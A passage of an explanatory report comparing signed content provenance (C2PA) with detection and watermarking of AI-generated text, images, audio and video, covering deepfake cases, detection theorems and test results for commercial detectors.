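# Authenticating genuine content versus detecting synthetic content as defenses against AI deception

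## The two strategies and the terms they use

Generative AI can produce a photograph, a voice or a video of a real person that passes for a recording. People who want to limit the resulting deception have two broad strategies. The first is to authenticate genuine content. The maker of a recording attaches a cryptographic signature, and anyone who receives the file can check where it came from and whether someone has changed it. The second is to detect synthetic content. Software examines the file for signs that a machine made or altered it, without any help from the maker. Engineers call a file's recorded origin and editing history its provenance. The main open standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body formed in 2021 from a project led by Adobe and another led by Microsoft and the BBC.

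A case from November 2026 shows how the two strategies differ. On 8 November the news agency ANI posted footage of India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, giving Diwali greetings to soldiers at a war memorial in Sikkim. Within days a version was circulating with the same pictures but different words, in which the minister told the troops that their morale was very low and so was his. Anika K (2026) investigated the clip for the Indian news site The Quint in *Video of Rajnath Singh Talking About 'Low Morale' in Indian Army*. K traced the clip to the ANI footage with a reverse image search, and found a longer version on the minister's official YouTube account that did not contain the remark. K also ran the clip through two detectors. Hiya's voice detector flagged the audio as AI, and Hive Moderation rated it 99.4 percent likely to contain AI-generated speech. Two weeks later, K (2026) reported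 another deepfake of the minister, about fighter jets, in *Viral Video of Rajnath Singh Commenting on BJP’s ‘Rafale Scam’*.

K mentions no signature check, and checking the fake alone would probably have shown little. If the clip was unsigned, the tool would have reported that it found no signature, as it does for every genuine clip that nobody signed. A check on ANI's original footage would have been more useful, because if ANI had signed it, anyone with a copy could have confirmed that it came from ANI and had not been altered since. A detector's verdict on the fake may be wrong, while a signature gives near-certainty about the genuine file if somebody signed it. K's strongest evidence was the original footage, and relying on it amounts to checking provenance by hand.

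### How signing works

A signature begins with a hash, a short value of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The signer also has two matched keys, which are just very large numbers: a secret key that only the signer holds, and a public key that anyone may have. From the hash and the secret key, the signer's software computes the signature. For a file *m*, a hash function H, a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk*:

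*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

Someone who later receives a file *m′* together with *s* computes

Verify(*pk*, H(*m′*), *s*)

and the check succeeds only if *m′* is identical to *m* and *s* came from the secret key that matches *pk*. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a passing signature without that secret key.

A signature ties a file to a key but not to a person, since anyone can generate a pair of keys and label them "Ministry of Defence". A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given website, company, person or device. A certificate authority issues it, in principle after checking the applicant, and signs it with its own key. The authority's signature must be checked too, so certificates form a chain from the signer's certificate, through any intermediate authorities, to a root authority that the checking software already recognises. The software's list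 of recognised authorities is its trust list. Web browsers use the same kind of system, known as the web PKI (public key infrastructure), to check which website they have reached.

Under the C2PA specification, a signed file contains the certificates of the signer and the intermediate authorities, and the validator (the checking tool) supplies only the root certificates. Whoever controls the list of trusted roots, called the trust list, therefore decides whose signatures are accepted. C2PA maintains a trust list that every validator must include, but the specification recommends letting users add authorities they trust.

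If a thief obtains a secret key, or an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, the authority can revoke the certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires. This only helps if the revocation reaches the validator. C2PA recommends that signing software check the certificate with the authority's status service just before signing and store the response in the file. A validator can also check online. If it doesn't, or receives no response, the specification treats this as informational rather than as a failure. Only a response of "revoked" counts against the signature. A validator that never checks may therefore keep accepting a thief's signatures until the certificate expires.

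Expiry creates a problem for honest signers too, because photographs outlast certificates. To solve it, an independent authority issues a time-stamp, which is a signed statement that the file and its signed record existed at a given moment. C2PA (2025) explains that without a time-stamp, the record becomes invalid once the certificate expires.

### What a manifest contains and what "valid" means

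C2PA combines these parts in a manifest, the signed record of a file's origin and edits. The public name for manifests is Content Credentials. A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which gathers the assertions; and a signature on the claim. Two assertions are required. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other, called the hard binding, contains a hash that ties the manifest to the content.

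C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the May 2025 version of the specification, gives the example of a camera taking a photograph. The camera writes assertions about itself, adds a thumbnail and the hashes of the picture, lists all of these in a claim, signs the claim and embeds the result, called a manifest, in the JPEG file. If someone then edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one as an "ingredient". The resulting history can include the prompt that a user gave to an AI generator.

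A validator sorts manifests into three states. "Well-Formed" means that the manifest follows the rules of the format. "Valid" also requires that the signature passes, nobody has changed the manifest since signing, the signing fell within the certificate's lifetime, and the validator has not received a reply of "revoked". "Trusted" adds that the validator recognises the signer's certificate, normally because it leads back to an authority on the trust list. A separate test checks whether the content still matches the hard binding.

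C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that a "Valid" manifest is intact, but its signer may not be on the trust list. If ANI had signed its footage of the minister, a forger who changed the sound but left ANI's manifest in place would cause a mismatch, and the check would fail. If the manifest had been lost on the way, the validator would report "No Content Credentials found". A fake signed under a certificate from an unrecognised authority could come out as Valid but not as Trusted. A fake from a commercial AI generator that signs its output could correctly come out as Trusted, with an assertion that AI made it, so viewers have to read the manifest as well as the status.

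The viewer also has to notice who the signer is. The C2PA list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software, so a Trusted result usually confirms the identity of a camera, an application, or the company behind it. It does not mean that the person in the picture has endorsed it.

A valid signature also does not mean that the picture is true. C2PA does not judge whether provenance data are true, and Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft, add that trust in the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. The assertions in the provenance data can be false, for instance when the owner of a computer has tampered with the program that writes them. The content can also mislead even when every assertion is accurate. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) examined a doctored photograph that the White House had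 posted on X. If the White House had signed it, the signature would have passed every check.

### How detection works

Detection tries to identify synthetic content instead, and it doesn't require the person who made the content to do anything. A detector is usually a classifier, a program trained on many genuine and synthetic examples to pick up statistical differences between them. It gives each new item a score, and the tool flags the item as synthetic if the score is at or above a threshold *t*, which someone has to choose.

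Two kinds of error follow, each with its own rate:

- false positive rate = genuine items scoring at or above *t* ÷ all genuine items
- false negative rate = synthetic items scoring below *t* ÷ all synthetic items

Raising a detector's threshold for flagging content as synthetic means it wrongly flags less genuine content but misses more fakes. A single accuracy figure can obscure this tradeoff, so a fair comparison of detectors needs both error rates, measured at the same threshold and on similar material.

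A viewer also cannot work out from these rates alone how likely a flagged item is to be fake, because that depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips are synthetic, and a detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a false negative rate of 5 percent. It flags 95 of the fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so slightly more than half of its alarms are wrong, although both error rates look low. For the same reason, Hive's 99.4 percent does not by itself mean that the clip of the minister had a 99.4 percent chance of being fake. K could be confident because two detectors agreed and the original was available for comparison. A wholly invented scene has no original, so a viewer has to rely more on the score.

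### Watermarks

In this report, a watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator puts into its output so that a matching tool can recognise it later. Watermarking falls between the two strategies because it identifies synthetic content, as a detector does, but depends on cooperation from whoever runs the generator, much as a signature depends on cooperation. A watermark checker looks for one particular signal and can't identify output from a generator that never added it, though news reports often call the checker an "AI detector". Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no watermarks, and leave that content to detectors.

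The best-known AI watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add SynthID to its images alongside the C2PA manifests it had attached since 2024, and audio followed in July. OpenAI said it did this because a manifest can disappear when someone takes a screenshot of a picture, resizes it or uploads it to another site. A watermark is part of the pixels or the sound and survives more of this handling, but it holds far less information. Some watermarks hold only an identifying number that a tool can use to look up a lost manifest in a database.

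When a watermark is present, checking for it can settle a question quickly. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes how fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a widely shared image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. But the tools that read watermarks also make both kinds of error. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, found that Google's Gemini chatbot gave contradictory results for the same video file. The Intercept had a similar problem with the White House photograph. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI tools in it, then in a third test reported that Google's AI had not made it. In both cases the error may have come from the chatbot that relayed the result rather than from the watermark, but users cannot easily tell which.

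### Impersonation and persuasion

The fake of the Indian minister was an impersonation, meaning that it misrepresented who was speaking. Provenance addresses impersonation directly, because the real speaker or a known publisher can sign genuine content. Detection also applies, but only if the impostor used AI. In June 2026 the chief minister of Punjab, Bhagwant Mann, told reporters that someone had used a mask resembling him to film a damaging video. IANS's *Punjab CM Mann lays evidence to expose fake video row* (2026) reports Mann's evidence, which included a missing surgical scar and a location in Canada, a country he said he had not visited since 2016. If that account is right, a detector would have had no AI traces to find, and a camera that signs its footage would have signed the video while working correctly.

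AI content can persuade people without impersonating anyone. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked at four AI-made videos that appeared to show Muslims praying in the middle of busy British streets. The videos drew hundreds of negative comments from people who seemed to believe them. They had no particular speaker whose identity could be verified. Viewers needed to know that the scene had not happened, and the SynthID watermark in all four videos was of some use for that. An essay or advertisement can also be openly AI-written and published under its sponsor's real name. A signature on it would be correct, and a detector would be correct to flag it, but readers might find it just as convincing as before. Knowing the source helps only readers who would judge the argument differently because of it.

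### Four questions for comparing the strategies

Signing and detection differ mainly in what a positive result proves, who has to cooperate, what the absence of a result means, and what happens when a result is wrong.

The two strategies provide different kinds of evidence. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this data, while a detector's flag shows that the content resembles, to some degree, the synthetic examples the detector was trained on.

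Signing requires far more cooperation than detection. Camera makers, software companies and publishers have to attach manifests, platforms have to keep them, and viewers have to look at them. Detection requires none of this. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, expects detection to remain necessary because not everyone who makes or shares media will disclose its origin. The same agencies call detection "a passive approach" and a permanent game of cat and mouse, since each new generator may evade the detectors built for the previous one.

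The sources disagree somewhat about how to treat media without provenance data. NSA and its partners hold that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may withhold it for privacy or lack the equipment to add it. They worry that wide adoption will make the public suspicious of unsigned material without good reason. C2PA advises treating content with missing credentials "cautiously". The agencies' position seems safer as long as most genuine content is unsigned. A missing signature becomes informative when a particular speaker is known to sign everything, and NSA notes that fakes of people who consistently sign their media are harder to pass off as genuine. For AI markers, OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the manual for its checking service, warns that a "not detected" result does not prove that a human made the content, or even that OpenAI's own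 tools did not.

Finally, different errors do different damage. In a false negative, a detector fails to flag a fake, which then appears to have been cleared. Young and colleagues point out that the better a detector becomes, the more people will believe its remaining mistakes. A false positive discredits genuine content. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID checker had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not, and Google updated the tool. Such mistakes add to the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Young and colleagues regard a signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against such dismissals. But a thief who has the signing key can put a trusted name on a fake, which then passes a check that people have learned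 to regard as almost certain. Revocation can undo this only after someone has noticed the theft, and only for validators that check for it.

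## What theory says each strategy can guarantee

Cryptographers can prove much about the security of signatures, provided certain arithmetic problems are as hard as they appear. The best-known theorems about detectors instead set limits on how well any detector can perform.

### What an unforgeable signature guarantees

The usual definition of a secure signature comes from *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988). The attacker can have any messages signed, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. With such a scheme, an impostor who collected every video a news agency had ever signed, and talked the agency into signing a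 few more, would still have only a negligible chance of forging its signature on a fake.

The guarantee for Goldwasser and colleagues' scheme depends on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and a large enough quantum computer would make it easy. The guarantee also requires that nobody can find two files with the same hash. The signature covers only the hash, so anyone who found such a pair could move a signature from one file to the other. Cryptographers have tried to break the standard methods for decades, though, and the weak points of a signing system usually lie outside the cryptography.

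### Assumptions outside the mathematics

According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US standards institute NIST, a digital signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards. The mathematics can show that the information is unchanged, but it only partly establishes who signed it, because a signature identifies the signing key but not who owns it.

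The private key has to stay secret because signatures made with a stolen key are indistinguishable from the owner's. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, another NIST document, says that people relying on a signature also need assurance of who owns the key pair and that the owner has the private key.

Certificate authorities are supposed to provide that assurance, so authentication also depends on the validator's list of trusted authorities. A validator accepts a signer if any authority on its list vouches for them, so one careless authority may be enough to let an impostor in. Young and colleagues recommend updating these lists regularly as incidents come to light.

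Authentication also depends on the recording device. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to build in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the signing process. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can state how secure the signing environment is. Even with an enclave, the signature covers whatever reached the sensor, which may have been a staged scene or a picture on a screen.

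The signer also has to be honest. Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection, that a valid signature does not establish whether the recorded history is true or complete.

### The limit on detection

A detector has to rely on differences between what people make and what machines make, because it has no key to check. If those differences are small, no detector can work well, however well it is engineered. The theorem that makes this precise uses two quantities.

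Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources are. Imagine every possible text of a certain length. Human writers produce each text *x* with some probability *h*(*x*), and an AI model produces it with probability *m*(*x*). Then

TV = ½ Σ |*m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all the texts. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. It also has a practical meaning. Take any rule for flagging texts, and subtract the share of human texts it flags from the share of AI texts it flags. TV is the largest difference that any rule can achieve.

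AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

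AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The formula holds because a detector's catch rate, the share of AI texts it catches, can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV and can't exceed 1. Plotted against the false positive rate, the highest permitted catch rate starts at TV, rises to 1 and then stays flat. The area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula.

With TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, only modestly better than guessing. Performance looks worse at a threshold someone might use in practice. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts could catch at most 21 percent of AI texts.

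Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a detector used to accuse students of cheating should catch over 90 percent of AI texts with fewer than 1 percent false positives. They show that no detector can do this even when TV is 0.89. A detector can fail this standard and still have a high AUROC, since the formula allows an AUROC above 0.99 when TV is 0.88.

These limits also apply beyond text. When half of all items are synthetic, the smallest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and synthetic content. At TV = 0.2, that error is 40 percent. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) states the same formula for video and adds that two different ways of producing a video have no guaranteed minimum difference in their output.

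### How far apart the sources are

The theorem does not determine how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as models improve, they will imitate people more closely, which will shrink TV and make detection harder. They call this an assumption and tested it in two ways. First, they used an artificial language simple enough for TV to be computed exactly, and found that larger models came closer to the source they were imitating. Second, they compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after sorting all words and word-pieces into five groups to make the calculation manageable. The estimated TV fell as the model grew.

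This is fairly weak evidence about current systems. GPT-2 learned only to continue web text. Developers train today's chatbots further to give answers that people like, which may well make their prose less like ordinary human writing. Sorting the vocabulary into five groups also discards most of the information a detector could use.

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if an image generator reproduced the distribution of real pictures exactly, no detector could do better than always guessing whichever class is more common. They also trained generators on 19 collections of very small pictures and then trained detectors on the results. Detection was hardest for very simple collections, which the generators learned almost perfectly, and for very varied ones, where the variety hid the generators' mistakes. It was easiest for collections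 in between, and in a test on medical images it improved as the resolution rose. The strongest detector was almost always right on most of the collections, so those generators were still far from reproducing the real distribution exactly.

Showing that detection works on some kind of content is much easier than showing that it can't. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if a classifier has accuracy *a* on an even mix of human and AI texts, the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 95 percent would mean a TV of at least 0.9 for that material. A classifier that fails shows much less, since a better one might succeed.

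### Longer texts and repeated samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but thought the conclusion too pessimistic, because it applies to one sample at a time. Somebody who suspects a social media account is a bot, for example, can read hundreds of its posts.

If one coin is fair and another lands heads 55 percent of the time, the TV for a single toss is only 0.05, and one toss gives almost no evidence about which coin it was. After 1,000 tosses, the expected numbers of heads are 500 and 550, a gap of about three standard deviations, and it is usually easy to tell the coins apart. If the second coin landed heads 51 percent of the time, the TV would be one-fifth as large, and telling them apart as reliably would take 25 times as many tosses, or about 25,000.

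Chakraborty and colleagues derived the same relationship for text. To reach an AUROC of *ε*, the best possible detector needs a number of independent samples that grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − *ε*))

As long as TV for a single sample is above zero, enough samples will bring the AUROC as close to 1 as anyone likes. Experiments also showed this pattern. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

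The result depends heavily on the samples being independent and from the same source. Sentences in one essay share a topic and a style, so each adds less information than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences, but more of them are required. An account whose owner writes some posts and generates others violates the same-source assumption. And sometimes an investigator has only one short essay or voicemail and can't get more samples.

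Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, raised the required number of sentences again. Even an entirely machine-generated text contains stretches that a person might equally have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". If these make up a share *α* of the text, the main term in the formula grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *α*)². When half the text reads like human writing, a detector needs about four times as many sentences. Wu and colleagues used this finding to improve several existing detectors by filtering out the stretches that looked most human.

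Schnell seems right that the limit and the reply don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the two sources become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence it takes to tell them apart while they still differ. Schnell also cautions that, although a longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, the claim that its errors fall towards zero needs further assumptions about how the two kinds of writing differ.

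### Short texts and unusual writers

Length causes a further difficulty for anyone who has to choose a threshold. Many text detectors average a score over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and an average over few tokens is noisier. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens to a threshold that gives 1 percent false positives on passages of length *n*₀ when somebody applies it to passages of length *n*:

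false positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n*/*n*₀))

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. At half the original length the false positive rate is 5 percent, and at a quarter it is about 12 percent. The formula assumes that human writing has the same average score at every length, which was true for one of the three detectors tested. For the other two, human writing scored lower on average in short passages, so on those passages a threshold set on long text gave few false positives but missed nearly all the AI text.

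Janga and Zhan recommend setting a separate threshold for each range of text lengths and giving no verdict at lengths where the detector would miss too much AI text. For one simple detector, they estimated that catching 80 percent of AI text while wrongly flagging 5 percent of human text would require about 1,100 tokens, far more than most messages or posts contain.

Garland objects that the earlier theorems treat human writing as a single known source, whereas a university receives essays from thousands of people who all write differently, some of whom may write much like an AI model. Suppose that for 10 percent of students, the TV between their own writing and the model's output is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays must then flag at least 75 percent of the essays those students write themselves, so its false positive rate across the whole university is at least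 7.5 percent. If the university instead limits each student's risk of a false accusation to 1 percent, and the student closest to the model is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6 percent of AI essays.

Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the true ones. The argument depends on whether there are many such students. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same human diversity to defend detection, arguing that it makes human writing very difficult to imitate exactly. Both points can hold, since a model's writing can differ clearly from that of the population as a whole while closely resembling that of some members. A detector would then have good average accuracy but repeatedly misjudge the same people. Garland's limit applies only to detectors that see a single text, so using more evidence about each writer, such as drafts, earlier essays or an oral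 examination, avoids it.

### Whether a watermark can be permanent

A watermark avoids the detection bound by making a generator's output differ more from human work. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the total variation distance (TV) between the two can be high as a result. Detection then depends on whether the watermark stays in the output.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguished weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as copying and light editing. A strong watermark survives anything that an adversary with limited computing power can do without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

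- The adversary can judge whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original request.
- The adversary can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and that lead in a reasonable time to a wide range of other good responses.

A watermark can mark only a small share of the good responses to a request, because otherwise its checker would falsely flag a great deal of unmarked work. An adversary who can move freely among good responses will therefore very probably end up outside the marked share, even without the secret key or knowledge of which watermark is in use. The new response doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. If the request is for an essay, a different essay that would earn the same grade is enough.

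Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy, because a model that can produce good work should also be able to recognise it. They still see uses for weak watermarks, which can track exact copies and make misuse harder.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both on three text watermarks. In all 4,555 tests, language models could identify which of two starting texts an altered one came from, in some cases after 1,000 changes. If repeated changes really led to a wide range of responses, the altered texts would have lost all trace of their starting points. Automatic judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best was about 77 percent accurate. Removal succeeded 26 percent of the time, or about 10 percent after human reviewers excluded cases in which quality had suffered.

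These are good reasons to doubt that removal was easy with the tools of early 2025. They are weaker evidence about the future, because better models should make better judges, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. The tracing test may also be too strict, since an adversary only needs to reach an unmarked response, which can happen long before all trace of the starting point has gone.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that the assumption about judging quality fails for computer programs, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it does what was asked. But an adversary with one program could run some tests on it and accept a small risk of error, so the objection probably matters less in practice.

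A separate proof needs no assumptions about what an adversary can do. According to *CLUE-MARK* (2024), no image watermark can have all four of these properties: its checker doesn't flag unmarked images, its checker recognises marked ones, nobody without the key can notice the mark, and the mark stays readable after any change that preserves the image's quality. Designers have to give up at least one, and the obvious candidate is the last. That leaves a weak watermark, which may still be good enough when people have no particular wish to remove it.

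### When most flags are wrong

Even if a detector overcomes all these obstacles and performs well, most of its flags can be wrong when fakes are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 clips, 1 percent of them synthetic, a detector with a false positive rate of only 1 percent caught 95 percent of the fakes, but slightly more than half of its flags were wrong. If the false positive rate is 5 percent instead, the detector flags the same 95 fakes but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16 percent, are right. Schnell works through the same numbers for student essays and then supposes that half of the essays come from AI. In that case, 95 percent of the same detector's flags would be right.

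This detector is 19 times as likely to flag a synthetic item as a genuine one, so a flag is considerable evidence that an item is synthetic. But genuine items outnumber synthetic ones by 99 to 1, so a flagged item is still more likely to be genuine. A platform that scans everything its users upload is in this position. A fact-checker who examines only clips that already look suspicious sees a much larger share of synthetic items, and can reasonably put more weight on the same flag.

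A platform could ask for a lower false positive rate. For 90 percent of flags to be right in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about 10 of the 9,900 genuine items, or roughly 0.1 percent. To do that while still catching 95 percent of the fakes, the TV between the two kinds of content would have to be about 0.95, meaning they would be almost completely distinct.

### What a missing signature shows

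People can delete a signature even if they can't forge it, and someone making a fake never has to attach one. How well signing protects against fakes therefore depends on what viewers can conclude from an unsigned file.

Suppose again that 99 percent of 10,000 items are genuine, and that none of the fakes has a signature. If *g* is the share of all items that are genuine and *s* is the share of genuine items with a signature, then

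P(genuine, given no signature) = *g*(1 − *s*) / (*g*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *g*)

| Genuine items with a signature | Unsigned genuine items | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned item is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,405 | 100 | 98.9% |
| 95% | 495 | 100 | 83% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 100 | 9% |

If a viewer starts out 99 percent sure that an item is genuine, and 5 percent of genuine items have signatures, finding no signature lowers that confidence to 98.9 percent. Even if 95 percent of genuine items have signatures, about five in six unsigned items are genuine. An unsigned item is more likely to be fake than genuine only when about 99 percent or more of genuine items have signatures.

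As with the detector, the reason is that when fakes are rare, a small share of unsigned genuine content is enough to outnumber them. Treating every unsigned item as suspect amounts to running a detector that catches all the fakes but also flags every unsigned genuine item. At 95 percent adoption, this detector has a false positive rate of 5 percent and produces 495 false alarms, as many as the detector in the previous example.

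If no fakes have signatures, a signature shows that an item is genuine, even when few genuine items are signed. A newspaper that signs its photographs therefore benefits even if nobody else signs theirs. But this depends on the assumptions about keys and trust lists. If 5 percent of genuine items had signatures and 5 percent of fakes had accepted signatures made with stolen keys, a signed item would be no more likely to be genuine than an unsigned one.

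A single office or publisher can sign nearly all of its own output, though the internet as a whole is a long way from that. Suppose that half of the clips presented as official releases from a minister are fake, and that the minister's office signs 95 percent of its real ones. An unsigned clip then has about a 5 percent chance of being real. This reasoning works only for material the office would release, because a bystander's phone recording of the minister would lack the office's signature whether it was genuine or not.

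## Controlled tests of detectors for AI-generated text, images, video and voice

Only tests can show how far apart human and machine-made content are today, because the theorems don't establish it. Detector accuracy differs a good deal between media. The best commercial text detectors make few mistakes on ordinary passages, while published research detectors for video do little better than guessing on the output of current generators. Accuracy also depends on whether developers trained the detector on the generator that made the content, and on what happened to the file before it was checked.

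### Text

Two recent tests of commercial detectors contradict the common belief that text detectors do not work at all, though this is true of some older and free tools. As an example of the skeptical view, The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) cites a professor whose own research found text detectors unreliable.

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. All predate 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them. Epoch then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages under each of two conditions. In the first, the model read five passages by one of the authors and wrote a new piece in the same style.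 In the second, it received only a short request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted AI text missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 |
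| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 |

Pangram perfectly separated human text from AI text written from plain prompts. The total variation distance (TV) between the two must therefore be close to 1 for passages of this kind, so the limit on detection that Sadasivan and colleagues proved hardly matters here. The distance shrinks when a model imitates a particular author, most of all in scientific prose, where Pangram missed 16 of the 33 imitations that Gemini wrote. Epoch counted verdicts of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as misses. Counting them as catches would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6 percent for Pangram and 9 percent for GPTZero.

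Epoch does not report whether the detectors' makers had trained them on output from these three models. The makers probably had collected samples from the models because they are widely used, so the figures may not hold for a model in the first weeks after its release.

The zero false positives also deserve some caution. Epoch's 495 passages came from only 99 independent writers, five passages each, so finding no false alarms is compatible with up to about 3 percent of such writers having a style that triggers the detector. The writers were also professionals, whereas Garland worries about students who happen to write like a model. Even among the professionals, Originality.ai's errors were uneven, with 16 of its 19 false alarms on fiction, where it wrongly flagged about one passage in ten.

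Jabarian and Imas (2025) had reached a similar result the year before in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago study. They took 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set. They tested the same three commercial detectors and a free one, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

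Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 percent of AI passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to about 2 percent of human passages and missed at most 7 and 5 percent of AI passages, respectively. The free classifier wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages, depending on the genre, so someone who had tried only that tool could reasonably have concluded that detection doesn't work.

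These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the test passages themselves. They also report results at fixed thresholds, which are closer to what a customer would get. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1 and 3 percent of the AI ones. Originality.ai's scores ranked the passages well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them. At that setting it missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4, although it had missed less than 5 percent in any genre with the tuned thresholds.

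The detectors were less accurate on short passages, though the drop was smaller than one might expect from Janga and Zhan's estimate for one simple detector. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5 percent, and it missed few AI passages outside a very small group of news items. GPTZero missed up to a fifth of the short AI-generated restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages.

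Whether text detectors work depends heavily on the detector. Jabarian and Imas also put the AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool that promises to make AI text look human. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. Originality.ai missed around 5 percent of the longer ones and up to 21 percent of the shorter ones, and GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

Neither study covers text that a person drafted and a model then polished, though such polishing may be the most common use of AI in writing. Jabarian and Imas note that institutions would first have to decide whether they want to flag this kind of text.

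### Images and video found online

The most optimistic figure for images and video comes from Microsoft, where Young and colleagues suggest that proprietary detectors could reach about 95 percent accuracy when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. They introduce the number with "we can speculate", so it is an informed guess from a company that builds detectors, not a published test result. They contrast it with off-the-shelf image detectors, whose precision was below 70 percent in a 2025 paper by Shilin Yan and colleagues. Precision is the share of flagged items that are synthetic, and it depends on how common fakes are in the test, so comparing it with an accuracy figure doesn't show how much better the proprietary detectors are.

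The weakness of the off-the-shelf tools is real, however. *DetectZoo* (2026) re-ran 15 published image detectors on five image collections. The results mostly matched those in the original papers. But on Chameleon, Yan and colleagues' collection of highly realistic AI images, every detector did much worse and many performed close to chance.

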